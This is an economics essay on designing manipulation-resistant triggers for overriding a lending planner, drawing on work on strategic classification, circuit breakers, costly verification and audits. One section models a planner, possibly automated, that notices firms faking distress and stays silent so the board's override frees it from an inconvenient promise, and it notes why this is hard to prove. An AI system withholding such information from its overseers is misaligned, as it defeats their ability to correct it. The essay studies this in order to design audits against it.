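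Obstfeld's model has multiple outcomes because the policymaker chooses when to devalue and does so more readily if people expect him to. If a binding rule set how large a shock must be to allow a devaluation, only one expectation would be correct, because nobody in the model can influence the shocks. Taking away the board's discretion over relief credits would still leave two stable outcomes. The relief-credit trigger is already fixed at 16, and both outcomes exist because firms' investments change the true state.

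### Indicators that already reflect the override

A board that distrusts late payments as an indicator might look for one that firms can't easily move, such as the share price of the region's main bank. Traders have money at stake and may know more than the board does. But a share price reflects what traders expect to happen, including the override.

Suppose a bank's share is worth θ if the board does nothing and θ + 4 if it grants relief. Traders know θ, but the board sees only the price and wants to grant relief only when θ is below 10. If traders expect it to do that, a weak bank with θ = 8 trades at 12 because relief will add 4. A healthy bank with θ = 12 also trades at 12 because it will get no relief, so the board can't tell the two apart. If the board always grants relief at a price of 12, the healthy bank's share is worth 16 rather than 12, and if it never does, the weak bank's share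 is worth 8, so no rule based on the price alone can grant relief exactly when θ is below 10.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that a decision-maker can escape this circle only if its own information is fairly good. If the board's estimate of θ is never wrong by more than 1.5, it will be at most 9.5 for the weak bank and at least 10.5 for the healthy one, so the price and the estimate together identify the bank. If the estimate can be wrong by 3, an estimate of 10 is possible for either bank. In general, the largest possible error must be less than half of what the intervention adds at the point where the board is indifferent, so here it must be less than 2.

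Bond and colleagues found that if the board's information only just meets this condition, the board may still intervene too often when it relies on share prices. If its information is much worse, no price is consistent with both what traders expect and what the board then does. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading over some range of θ, in which case the indicator would disappear just when the board needed it. A market price can therefore only supplement what a board knows, even when traders are perfectly informed.

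The problem does not arise if an intervention lowers the price. When a regulator sells off a bank's assets to repay depositors, shareholders lose, so weak banks trade below healthy ones and each price corresponds to one state. Emergency relief raises a weak bank's price, so the same price can correspond to more than one state. Bond and colleagues suggest a separate market in a security that pays out if the intervention happens. In the example, a price of 12 would identify the weak bank if trading in that security also showed that relief was almost certain.

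Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, had already found the problem in central banking. They showed that typically no equilibrium exists if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts of inflation. If the bank always succeeded, forecasters would always predict the target, and the bank could no longer learn from their forecasts how to reach it. Looser rules based on forecasts were prone to multiple equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

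A government that acts on prices may also reduce the information in them. Bond and Goldstein (2009) show in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if the government learns from the price. For example, a trader who discovers that a bank is failing can profit by betting against it, but not if his bet lowers the price and leads the government to rescue the bank.

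The relief-credit index is less exposed than a share price because it counts events that have already happened. But a lender that expects emergency relief next month may extend a struggling firm's loan instead of recording a late payment. That expectation would then keep the index low, so the board might not grant the relief.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic override that halts trading when share prices fall by a publicly known amount. Traders usually don't want the halt, but expecting it can still change what they do. Suppose trading will stop when an index has fallen by 5%, and the index is already down 4.5%. A trader who needs cash that day has a reason to sell at once, before a halt prevents it, and her sale pushes the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

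In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. On both days, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator then suspended the scheme. The magnet effect predicts such rapid falls towards the closing threshold, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and nobody can observe how far they would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

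Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, state that circuit breakers and trading halts have been effective at containing the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, though they cite no study for this claim. They expect such rules to work less well against AI systems, which may anticipate the authorities' response and move their trades to other markets.

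Neither the Chinese case nor Danielsson and Uthemann's claim settles how strong the magnet effect is, but for relief credit the direction of the incentive matters more. Most traders who rush towards a halt would prefer to avoid it, whereas firms want the relief and so have a stronger reason to move the index. But a firm's late payments add up over weeks, so the board has time to look into a sudden rise.

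### The case for a known automatic trigger

Danielsson and Uthemann still recommend automatic triggers, because they think a known trigger can prevent a crisis. In their model, each investor either runs, by selling and withdrawing money, or stays. The financial system can survive if a share θ of investors runs, but a crisis occurs if more do. Running yields 0. Staying costs c and pays b only if there is no crisis, so an investor who stays gets b − c without a crisis and −c with one.

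When investors rely on private information, a run succeeds if θ is below c/b. AI traders who can get out faster than people make runs more likely. If a fraction μ of investors are AI systems that always get out in time, and people get out in time with probability p, the critical level of θ becomes

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and human investors have a 50% chance of getting out in time. If all investors are human, a crisis occurs when θ is below 0.2. That threshold rises to 0.3 if half the investors are AI systems, and to 0.4 if all of them are.

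AI traders are also likely to rely on similar data and similar models. If their shared information is precise enough relative to each trader's private information, the same conditions can lead to either a run or calm, because each trader does what it expects the others to do.

A precommitted lending facility can rule out the run. Suppose staying costs 4 and pays 10 if there is no crisis, so a stayer gains 6 in calm times and loses 4 in a crisis. If the central bank guarantees that a stayer will receive 5 in a crisis, a stayer gains at least 1, which is better than running. Everyone stays, and the central bank never has to pay. But traders have to believe the guarantee. If they think it will be honoured with probability q, it is worth 5q to them in a crisis, so staying is the safe choice only if q is above 80%.

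That is an argument against leaving the decision to a committee. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which is too fast for a person to approve each response. They add that AI traders may run early if they judge the central bank to be unprepared. Central banks have traditionally preferred to leave markets uncertain about when they will lend, partly to discourage reckless borrowing, but in this model that uncertainty makes a run more likely.

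### An escape clause that punishes

Christiano and Takahashi (2018), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, defend known triggers on different grounds. In their model, a central bank that simply raises interest rates when inflation rises can end up at its inflation target, with runaway inflation, or with falling prices. Under their escape clause, if inflation leaves a set range, the central bank switches to a fixed rate of money growth that brings inflation back.

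The clause works through what each firm expects other firms to do. Let π be the amount by which a firm expects inflation to exceed the target. If π is above the range, the firm foresees high interest rates now and low inflation next period, which together mean a recession. Wages fall in a recession and so do the firm's costs. If money growth under the clause is set to match the inflation target, the best price increase for the firm, also measured relative to the target, is

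x = [1 − φ(γ + ψ)/(γ − 1)] × π,

where φ now measures how strongly the central bank responds to inflation, and γ and ψ describe households' preferences. With φ = 1.5, γ = 4 and ψ = 1, x is −1.5π. A firm that expects others to raise prices too much would do best to raise its own by less than the target rate. But all firms reason in the same way, so high inflation can't be what they all expect, and the clause never comes into force.

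Cochrane (2011) objected that such a clause rules out bad outcomes only by threatening something impossible, which nobody would believe. Christiano and Takahashi reply that the threat is impossible in his model because he assumes output is fixed, which rules out a recession. If output can fall, the central bank can carry out the threat.

Christiano and Takahashi also show why the range shouldn't be too narrow. If it allowed no deviation from the target, as Atkeson and colleagues (2010) had proposed, tiny pricing mistakes by a few firms would set off the trigger by accident. The relief-credit promise has a similarly small margin for accidents. Real distress sets off its trigger in 20% of seasons, and firms turn fragile if it fires in more than 25%, so more than one accidental firing every twenty seasons would undo the promise.

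### When each side is right

Danielsson and Uthemann's model takes the strength of the financial system, θ, as given. In practice, θ depends partly on the risks investors take beforehand. Without the guarantee, staying earns 6 if there is no crisis and loses 4 if there is one, so an investor who plans to stay gains on average from a larger position only if the chance of a crisis is below 60%. With the guarantee, staying earns either 6 or 1, so the investor gains from a larger position however likely a crisis is. If everyone takes larger positions, θ falls, and the central bank may have to pay for real losses that its guarantee encouraged.

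Danielsson and Uthemann recognise this moral hazard and suggest that the facilities should require collateral and lend less than it is worth. Danielsson (2025), in the slides *AI and financial stability*, argues that a trigger set at a known fall in prices can keep moral hazard low, but concedes that a poorly designed one allows gaming. The relief-credit example shows how much the terms matter. If the board made relief less generous, so that a fragile firm gained only 0.9 from it instead of 3, a firm would benefit from being fragile only if relief came in more than 53% of seasons. Relief comes less often than that in every row of the table.

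An automatic facility is easiest to justify against pure panic, where investors would all be fine if they all stayed. Suppose that in half of the seasons when the relief-credit index reaches 16, it does so only because lenders fear that others will call in their loans. A credible promise to replace any called-in loan on the same terms would stop these panics, so the trigger would fire in 10% of seasons instead of 20%. Firms would then have even less reason to be fragile, and the trigger would strengthen the planner's promise. The facility would do little good if the distress came from drought or from firms' own thin reserves.

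Christiano and Takahashi's clause largely avoids moral hazard because firms gain nothing by triggering it. High inflation brings a recession, which hurts the firms that raised their prices. Emergency relief rewards the firms whose distress triggered it, so it can't deter them in the same way. A trigger that punished fragility would have to tighten credit after a bad season. Christiano and Takahashi assume that the central bank is fully committed to its rule, but a board that sees firms struggling would be strongly tempted to help them instead, like the government on the flood plain.

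A relief-credit board therefore has little reason to be reassured by either model. A bad season unfolds over weeks, so the board has time to deliberate and gains little from automatic relief. Firms can raise the index through their own investments, and they profit when it reaches the threshold. An AI planner that managed lending between banks would gain more from an automatic response, because a panic could spread before anyone had time to meet.

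### A planner that welcomes a manufactured trigger

Someone still has to notice that firms are manipulating the index, and the planner is often best placed to do so. It has good reason to report the manipulation if it is worse off when the board steps in, but it may prefer to stay silent if it finds its own promise burdensome.

Suppose the planner's objective is the region's output. After a poor season the true state is 13, and the region would lose 5 in output under the modest terms but only 2 under emergency terms. Under the formula, the planner may not offer better terms. Firms then withhold payments until the index reaches 16. The planner can see from bank records that the firms could have paid. If it tells the board, the rule stays in force and the region loses 5, but if it says nothing, the board grants relief and the region loses 2.

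By staying silent the planner gains 3 this season, but firms learn that manipulation works. Suppose they turn fragile as a result and this costs the region 2 in every later season. If the planner gives each season a weight of γ relative to the one before, the later losses are worth

2γ/(1 − γ)

to it now. That exceeds 3 only if γ is above 0.6, so a planner that cares less than that about the future stays silent. Even a patient planner will stay silent if, like Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, it takes firms' expectations as given, because it then doesn't count the later losses at all.

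This kind of evasion is hard to prove because the planner has followed its formula, the payments really were late, and the board has applied its published rule. In Obstfeld's model, a personal penalty for devaluing holds the policymaker to his promise. The relief planner faces no such penalty, because the board suspends the rule. The board will record the override as correcting an error, although the planner's forecast was sound and the override really served to drop a promise that had become inconvenient. Board members who would rather help struggling firms than refuse them also have little reason to ask whether the payments were late on purpose.

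## Choosing the indicator and the form of the trigger

The designer of a trigger must decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, whether the override starts all at once, and how much to tell firms beforehand. Suppose, as before, that relief is worth 8 to the region's firms acting together, that moving the index by m costs them m²/2, and that the planner's rule is wrong when the true state is 16 or more. With a threshold of 16, firms push the index up to the threshold from true states as low as 12, and half of the board's overrides are spurious. The board can reduce that share, but only by giving up some speed, accuracy or credibility.

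### Who can move the indicator

The board can have an outside office write the forecast in the relief-credit index, but it can't stop firms from affecting the other half, which measures their own distress. It could instead measure something that nobody in the region controls, such as rainfall, though the Colorado ranchers still tampered with the gauges. Rainfall would also reveal only some of the planner's errors. For example, the planner might misjudge the price of grain in a season with plenty of rain, and the rainfall data wouldn't show it.

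A cruder indicator can still be the better choice. Suppose a rainfall trigger fires in 60% of the seasons when the planner's rule is wrong and mistakenly fires in 5% of the others. With the earlier values (10 for a season when the rule is right, −10 when it is wrong and 0 after an override), the rainfall trigger is worth an average of 6.8 a season. The distress index was worth 8 without manipulation and 6 with a range of 4, so it is better than the rainfall trigger only if the range is below 2.4.

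Another option is to adjust the indicator for outside events. Bilbiie and Stasavage (2004), in *Incomplete Fiscal Rules with Imperfect Enforcement*, compare two limits on government deficits. The first limits the actual deficit, and it needs an escape clause for severe shocks because the deficit grows in a recession as tax revenue falls. The second limits the structural deficit, which leaves out the effect of the business cycle. In their model the structural limit is better for welfare, provided everyone can agree on a verifiable measure of the structural deficit.

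They argue that it may also be more credible. A government that expects the escape clause to excuse it in some years needs a higher penalty in the others to make it comply. If the clause applies in 20% of years, the penalty has to be 1.25 times as large as it would be without the clause, and if manipulation doubles that share to 40%, it has to be 1.67 times as large. But people may not believe that anyone will impose a penalty out of proportion to the offence, such as a long prison sentence for a parking violation.

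For relief credit, the equivalent would be an index that subtracts the distress a drought normally causes. Someone would have to estimate that normal effect, and an estimator with a stake in the result could move the index, just as a firm could by paying late.

The board also has to trust its indicator. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that others might be manipulating. When manipulators were in the market, managers underused the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating prices.

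### Combining several measures

The plain average of a late-payment score (which costs m²/6 to move by m) and a lay-off score (which costs m²/2) had a range of 4. If the board instead requires both scores to reach 16, firms have to move each by the full gap, and the range falls to 3.5.

A third score that is expensive to move makes more difference. Suppose the board adds electricity use, which costs 2m² to move because a factory has to stop its machines. If the trigger uses the average of all three scores, the range is 2.7. If it requires all three to reach 16, the range is 1.7, because firms can no longer avoid moving the most expensive score.

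Requiring all three scores to register distress also misses more real errors. If each score independently misses real distress one time in ten, all three register it in only 73% of cases. Accepting any two of the three raises this to 97%, but firms can manipulate just the two scores that are cheapest to move, and the range returns to 3.5. Extra scores also add little protection if a single act moves several of them. A factory that closes for a month lays off workers, misses payments and uses less electricity.

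Requiring the index to stay at 16 for three months has a similar effect to adding a measure. If each month of manipulation costs the same, the range falls from 4 to 2.3. Relief then arrives two months later, which may be after sowing.

This conflict between speed and accuracy remains even with a more searching test. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model an employer who keeps a worker on costly probation and chooses at each moment how to test him, while a bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost. To deter manipulation, the employer must limit how intensively she tests, because a bad worker gains more from faking a more revealing result. If she can't commit to future tests, she either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. If she can commit, she keeps the test the same throughout probation, even when she is nearly certain what the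 worker is like. This suggests that a relief board should fix its schedule of measurements in advance and not intensify it as the index approaches 16.

### Weighting measures by what they cost to move

A measure that firms can move easily may still carry useful information, and the board can keep some of that information by giving the measure less weight instead of leaving it out. The Kenyan phone experiment, mentioned earlier as a way to estimate the cost of manipulation, also tested this idea. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports its latest results.

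Let x be how a person uses the phone when nothing depends on it, β the weights in the decision rule, and C the costs of changing each habit. If costs are quadratic, a person who faces the rule moves to

x + C⁻¹β.

The robust method picks the weights that best fit the behaviour those weights will produce, whereas an ordinary statistical method picks the weights that best fit x.

One rule paid people whom the app judged to be high earners. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the ordinary method paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Texts were far easier to change, with a cost parameter of 0.035 against 0.48 for calls. The robust method therefore cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but reduced the payment for calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren,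 Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list this parameter for every habit they paid people to change. For average call length it is above 3 million, which in effect means that payments did not change call length.

In the last stage of the experiment, participants faced either the ordinary rule or the robust one. Some knew only what the app was meant to predict, and others also saw the formula and an earnings calculator. The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what people received and what their real characteristics warranted, across all the rules tested.

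| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The loss from disclosure was smaller with the robust rule in each version of the study. In the latest version, it is 23% for the ordinary rule, the same as in the 2020 version, and 9.3% for a policymaker who switches to the robust rule when disclosing the formula, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. An intermediate version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), gave 17% for the ordinary rule and 6% for the robust one.

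The evidence is good for the rules as a group but weak for any single rule. When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's advantage in guessing income was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much accuracy a robust method would preserve in an indicator that was accurate to begin with.

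A board without the money for such an experiment could start from informed guesses. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30, but the researchers' simulations suggest that they would still be useful for predicting income. A disclosed income rule based on the guesses would have had an error of $3.64 in the simulations, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. The guesses did not improve a rule for predicting intelligence.

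Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who then alters his data at a cost to get a favourable result. The Jury wants to classify him by his original data. For certain kinds of cost function, the paper gives efficient methods for finding a rule as close to the best possible as one likes.

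In general, though, no known method finds a near-optimal rule for a large problem in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that efficient methods cannot find even a rule that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same. A board with three or four scores can try many combinations of weights. If a planner's index had hundreds of components, the board might never know how far its weights were from the best ones, which is a good reason to keep the index short.

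### Raising the threshold

A board that must use a manipulable index can allow for the manipulation when it sets the threshold. If it raises the threshold from 16 to 20, firms that can inflate the index by up to 4 can reach it only when the true state is at least 16. The trigger then fires in exactly the seasons when the planner's rule is wrong.

Firms in those seasons have to inflate their readings to get the relief they were meant to have. At a true state of 16 this costs 8, the full value of relief, and at 20 it costs nothing. The average cost is 2.67, a third of the value of relief. Firms spent the same amount on average to manufacture triggers when the threshold was 16, so the change only moves the cost from firms that should not get relief to firms that should.

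The result has a counterpart in the theory of tests. As *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) explains, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a test whose inputs people can falsify at a cost. The best design sets the pass mark above the true standard, so that even qualified people must make an effort to pass. The paper's term for this is "productive falsification".

The higher threshold works only if the board knows the manipulation range. If manipulation is four times as expensive (c = 4), the range is 2 and firms can reach 20 only from a true state of 18, so genuine cases between 16 and 18 get no relief. If instead relief lasts three years rather than one, the range is 6.9 and firms can reach the threshold from about 13.

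Differences between regions cause unfairness as well as error. Eight firms that can't cooperate will each move the index by at most half a point, so their region gets relief only at 19.5 or above, while a region with a strong trade association gets it at 16. Firms that falsify their accounts also do better than firms that refuse to. A board would find it awkward to prosecute false reports when it has set its threshold on the assumption that firms will make them.

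### Phasing the override in

The board can also replace the jump with a ramp. Suppose there is no relief below a reading of 12 and full relief at 20, and that it rises steadily in between. Relief is worth 8 in full and the ramp is 8 points long, so each further point on the index is worth 1. An agent at true state s who moves the index by m onto the ramp gains

(s + m − 12) − m²/2.

The best choice is m = 1, where the marginal cost of moving the index equals the marginal gain. No agent moves the index by more than that, whereas under a jump an agent may move it by up to 4. Moving it by 1 costs 0.5, so an agent below the ramp gains only if s is above 11.5, that is, within half a point of the ramp.

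More agents manipulate than before, because almost anyone on the ramp gains a little by it, but their total spending falls from an average of 0.53 a season to 0.20. Relief averages 25% of what it would be if the board granted it in full every season, compared with 40% under the jump at 16. Earlier, firms turned fragile once relief came in more than 25% of seasons, so the ramp brings the promise back to that threshold, with no margin of safety.

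The ramp has to be long. The most that anyone moves the index is B/(cw), where w is the ramp's length, so doubling the length halves that maximum. A ramp of only 2 points would achieve nothing, because some agents would still move the index by 4 points.

A ramp can stop manipulation entirely. Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied contracts in which only one party sees what happened and can disguise it at a cost, a problem they called costly state falsification. Suppose every point of movement costs firms 1.2, including the first. Nobody manipulates on a ramp that pays 1 per point, but firms up to about 6.7 points away would still have reason to manipulate for a jump worth 8. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that removing the incentive to falsify spares people the cost of falsifying and avoids harm to others.

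In practice, the override has to be applied in degrees. If the board's emergency interest rate is two percentage points below the planner's, a reading of 16 could lower the rate by one point. The board could also phase in its authority, approving only the largest loans at 12 and more of them as the index rises. If it did this in four equal steps, each worth 2, agents would still move the index by up to 2 points to reach the next step.

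Other overrides have no useful halfway point. A levee built to half its height may protect nobody, and if the planner is working from corrupted data, following its recommendations halfway leaves half the error in place.

The table compares the three designs using the earlier values of 10, −10 and 0, on the assumption that a partial override moves the result proportionally towards 0. It excludes what firms spend on manipulation. Having no trigger is worth 6.

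| Cost of manipulation | Jump at 16 | Jump at 20 | Ramp from 12 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (c = 0.25) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| As assumed (c = 1) | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| High (c = 4) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Nobody manipulates | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Each jump is best in one situation, so the designer has to know the situation beforehand. A jump at 20 is no better than no trigger if manipulation is very cheap or if nobody does it. The ramp is never the best by much, but it is always at least slightly better than no trigger. A designer with only a rough idea of c should therefore probably use a ramp if the remedy allows it.

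A planner that avoids overrides also reacts to the ramp. With the random noise assumed earlier, it made its terms 14 units too strict when it lost 10 from a full override. If its loss from a partial override is proportionate, it makes them 13.2 units too strict. The improvement is small, although the planner now loses something in most seasons, when before it never did.

### Why the board may abandon a gentle rule

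Manipulation on the ramp harms the board's information mainly because agents' costs differ. If all agents had the same costs, the board could correct almost every reading by subtracting the same amount, which is 1 when c = 1. But agents with c = 0.25 raise the index by 4, and agents with c = 4 raise it by only 0.25, so a reading of 16 can mean a true state of 12 or of 15.75.

Frankel and Kartik analyse the resulting trade-off in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). The more a decision responds to people's data, the more people manipulate the data, and the less informative the data become. Frankel and Kartik argue for committing to respond less than the data seem to justify.

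An invented example shows why this takes commitment. Measure the true state s and the reading x from their averages, and let the board grant relief of β times x when the ideal amount is s. Firms differ in how easily they can manipulate. Call this difference g, and suppose that it varies as much as s does but is unrelated to it. Firms manipulate more when the board responds more, so x = s + βg. As a fraction of the error that the board would make by ignoring the index, its average squared error is

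(1 − β)² + β⁴.

A board that takes readings at face value sets β at 1 and does no better than if it ignored them. If it keeps re-estimating β from recent data, it settles at 0.68, with an error of 32%. The best choice is 0.59, with an error of 29%. But once firms have adapted to 0.59, the board will see from its records that 0.74 would have fitted better. If it updates β to fit, firms adapt again, and β drifts back to 0.68.

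The board is then in the same position as the government on the flood plain. An automatic ramp would hold the board to its promise, but the board could no longer ignore an odd reading.

### Secret and random triggers

A board whose remedy is all-or-nothing can reproduce the ramp's incentives by secretly drawing the threshold at random each season, with every value from 12 to 20 equally likely. A reading of x in that range then brings full relief with probability (x − 12)/8. Each point is again worth 1 to firms that care only about their average gain, so they move the index by at most 1. Tossing a coin whenever the index reached 16 would deter gaming much less, because firms would still push the index up to 16 from as far as 2.8 points below. It would also refuse half of the genuine cases. The drawback of a random threshold is that a region at 14 may get full relief while one at 18 gets none.

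A secret threshold that never changes gives less protection over time. If firms see no relief at a reading of 14 and relief at 17, they know the threshold lies between the two. They will then move the index by as much as 2.7, up from 1, and this maximum approaches 4 as they learn more.

In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy worked for a while. Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in habits went in the direction it rewarded, compared with only 39% among those who didn't see it. But participants had just a week and little money at stake. Björkegren and colleagues also recount a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to work out its formula. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

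The board could instead publish its measures but not say which of them will count. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) consider an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If he is risk-averse and doesn't know how the employer will weight the tasks, he spreads his effort more evenly, but he also bears more risk.

Firms that are willing to gamble may not respond in this way. Suppose the board picks at random between the late-payment score and the lay-off score. Firms close to the threshold move both scores, while those further away move only the late-payment score and hope the board picks it. This is worthwhile from as far as 4.9 points away, compared with only 4 points under the plain average of the two scores.

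Secrecy also weakens the promise that the trigger was meant to protect. If firms can't see the sign the board is waiting for, each override again makes them doubt its motives. The board can also cheat more easily, by claiming after a bad season that the threshold had been set low. Björkegren and colleagues object to deliberate vagueness because, they argue, people should know how they are being judged. They also note that European data-protection law requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

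A sealed draw would solve much of the trust problem. Before the season, the board could have an outsider draw the threshold and lodge it with a notary, or publish an encrypted record of it that nobody can alter. After the season, the board would reveal the threshold so that firms could check that it had followed its rule. Revealing an old threshold wouldn't help firms game the next one, because each season has a new draw.

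The draw would still make it harder for people to plan. In the earlier example of a financial run, a guarantee kept investors calm only if they were more than 80% sure of receiving it. With a threshold drawn between 12 and 20, they can't be that sure until the reading passes 18.4. A random trigger is therefore a poor choice for stopping a panic. A random trigger does less harm for relief credit, because the planner wants firms to keep their own reserves instead of counting on the board.

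## Limiting what an override can do, and checking it afterwards

The designs so far try to keep firms from moving the index, but they leave the emergency relief worth 8 to the firms. The board can also make the relief worth less to them. The manipulation range is √(2B/c), so if firms gain nothing when the trigger fires (B = 0), the range is zero however easily they can move the index.

### Restricting the remedy

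Suppose that when the index reaches 16, the board may repair the planner's data, restore the last policy an outsider verified, or pause the planner's new decisions. It cannot offer firms better terms than the formula gives them. B then falls towards zero, and raising the index costs firms more than they gain.

A pause also gives less help to firms in real trouble. Suppose it reduces the harm in a season when the rule is wrong from 10 to 4, while emergency relief would reduce it to zero. The rule is still worth 10 in the other 80% of seasons, so the region averages 7.2 with a pause. Emergency relief would average 8 if nobody manipulated the index, but with a range of 4 it averages only 6. The pause does more good here because firms no longer trigger it in seasons when the rule is right.

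Some parties can still gain from a pause. If the planner is about to raise the interest rate on the firms' 400 of loans by one percentage point, a year's pause saves them 4, and the range is 2.8. A pause is therefore worth most to firms when the planner is about to do something unpopular, whether or not the planner is right to do it. Firms may also prefer the last verified policy because it was more generous. Outsiders can gain too. A private lender gains customers when the planner stops lending, and an established firm benefits if the pause delays a loan to a new competitor.

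The board could remove most of the firms' gain by charging them the higher rate retroactively for the paused months if its review finds no error. The board could also have outsiders verify the policy often, so that the last verified version never differs much from the current one. Neither measure affects the private lender, who keeps the customers he has won.

Some errors can be put right only with money. A corrected map doesn't help families who have already built on land that the old map wrongly classed as dry, and a firm that received its loan after sowing can't use it that season. The board could pay such people the difference between what they received and what the formula would have given them on correct data. This payment would benefit them, but only by giving them what the planner had promised. The board would have to check that the data were wrong, because firms that falsified their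 records could claim that the planner had misjudged them. If the formula itself is at fault, it can't supply the correct amount, and someone has to decide what would have been fair.

### Investigating after the trigger fires

A board that keeps the full remedy can pay first and investigate later. Suppose it has a 25% chance of detecting a manufactured trigger and fines the firms 24 when it does. The firms then expect to lose 6 in fines, so their expected gain falls from 8 to 2 and the range falls from 4 to 2. The trigger fires in 30% of seasons instead of 40%, and a third of the overrides are spurious instead of half.

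| Expected fine | Expected gain | Manipulation range | Spurious share of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 41% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Raising expected fines from 0 to 6 halves the range, and raising them from 6 to 8 eliminates it. A board that stops at a moderate penalty therefore gets little benefit. If it also took back the relief, worth 8, the firms would lose 32 on detection and would expect to gain nothing. The Colorado ranchers repaid about twice their gain. At that rate, the board would have to detect half of all manufactured triggers to deter firms completely.

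With the fine of 24 and no repayment, the region averages 7.0 a season before the cost of investigating, compared with 7.2 under the pause. In general, the pause does better than this fine if it prevents at least half of the harm from the planner's errors.

The size of the fine is limited by how much firms can afford. If they could pay no more than 12 in total, the expected fine would be 3 and the range 3.2. Firms that have just had a bad season are the least able to pay, and a fine that bankrupts them causes the distress the scheme was meant to relieve.

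Fines deter only falsified and staged distress, because auditors will find nothing wrong with a firm that ran down its reserves. Fines should fall on the firms that moved the index, not on the whole region. This is fairer, and it also gives each firm more reason to leave moving the index to others, since it can then share in the relief without risking a fine.

### When verification is worth its price

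Investigating before paying avoids having to recover money from firms that have already spent it. Economists call this costly state verification, after Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In the model, an investor has a claim on a firm but can see the firm's income only if the firm submits to an audit, which uses up resources. Without an audit, the firm has to pay a fixed amount, because if the payment varied with the income it reported, it would always report the income that led to the lowest payment. The best contract without random audits therefore sets a fixed payment for good years, and an audit followed by a smaller payment for bad ones. Townsend pointed out that ordinary debt works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit, and so does insurance that leaves small losses uncovered.

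By the same logic, the relief board should verify only readings of 16 or more. If an audit always reveals the true state, and the board pays only when that state is at least 16, nobody gains by moving the index. The board then audits in 20% of seasons and raises the region's average from 6 to 8, which is worthwhile as long as each audit costs less than 10. The pause already gives an average of 7.2 without any audit, so auditing beats the pause only if each audit costs less than 4.

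Townsend also found that random verification can do better. Suppose the board audits one firing in four, refuses relief if it finds that firms manufactured the trigger, and fines them 24. Their expected gain from manufacturing it is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 24 = 0, so the board deters them completely at a quarter of the cost of auditing every firing. In theory, it could deter them with enormous fines and hardly any audits. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, regard that prediction as rather implausible and say a realistic analysis has to limit the punishment. They also note that random audits demand more trust, because outsiders can see whether an audit took place but not whether the board gave each firing a one-in-four chance. Choosing the audits by public lottery would help outsiders check this.

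A board that promises to audit every firing has a reason to stop once the audits have deterred manipulation, because each audit then finds real distress and seems a waste of money. Suppose an audit costs 3 and exposing a manufactured trigger saves 10. A board that decides afresh each time will audit only if it thinks more than 30% of firings are spurious. If it stops auditing, manipulation returns, so the spurious share will tend to settle at about 30%. *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2017) describes a similar result by Krasa and Villamil (2000), who found that borrowers sometimes misreport if lenders cannot commit to costly audits.

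If the board audits only the seasons when the trigger fires, it will miss the planner that stops at 14 to avoid setting it off. To catch this evasion, the board also has to audit some seasons when the trigger doesn't fire.

### Audits that make mistakes

An audit can also accuse firms that did nothing wrong. Suppose it does so in 5% of genuine firings and detects 25% of manufactured ones. If a third of all firings are manufactured, two in seven accusations are false. If better deterrence reduces the manufactured share to a tenth, almost two thirds of accusations are false, even though the audit's error rates have not changed. The board should therefore trust any single accusation less as deterrence improves.

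Audit mistakes also change which penalties are best. A board could audit a quarter as often and fine four times as much, 96 instead of 24. Guilty firms would still lose 6 on average, and honest firms in real distress would still lose an average of 1.2 to false accusations. But an honest firm that was wrongly fined would now lose 96 in a season when it was already struggling.

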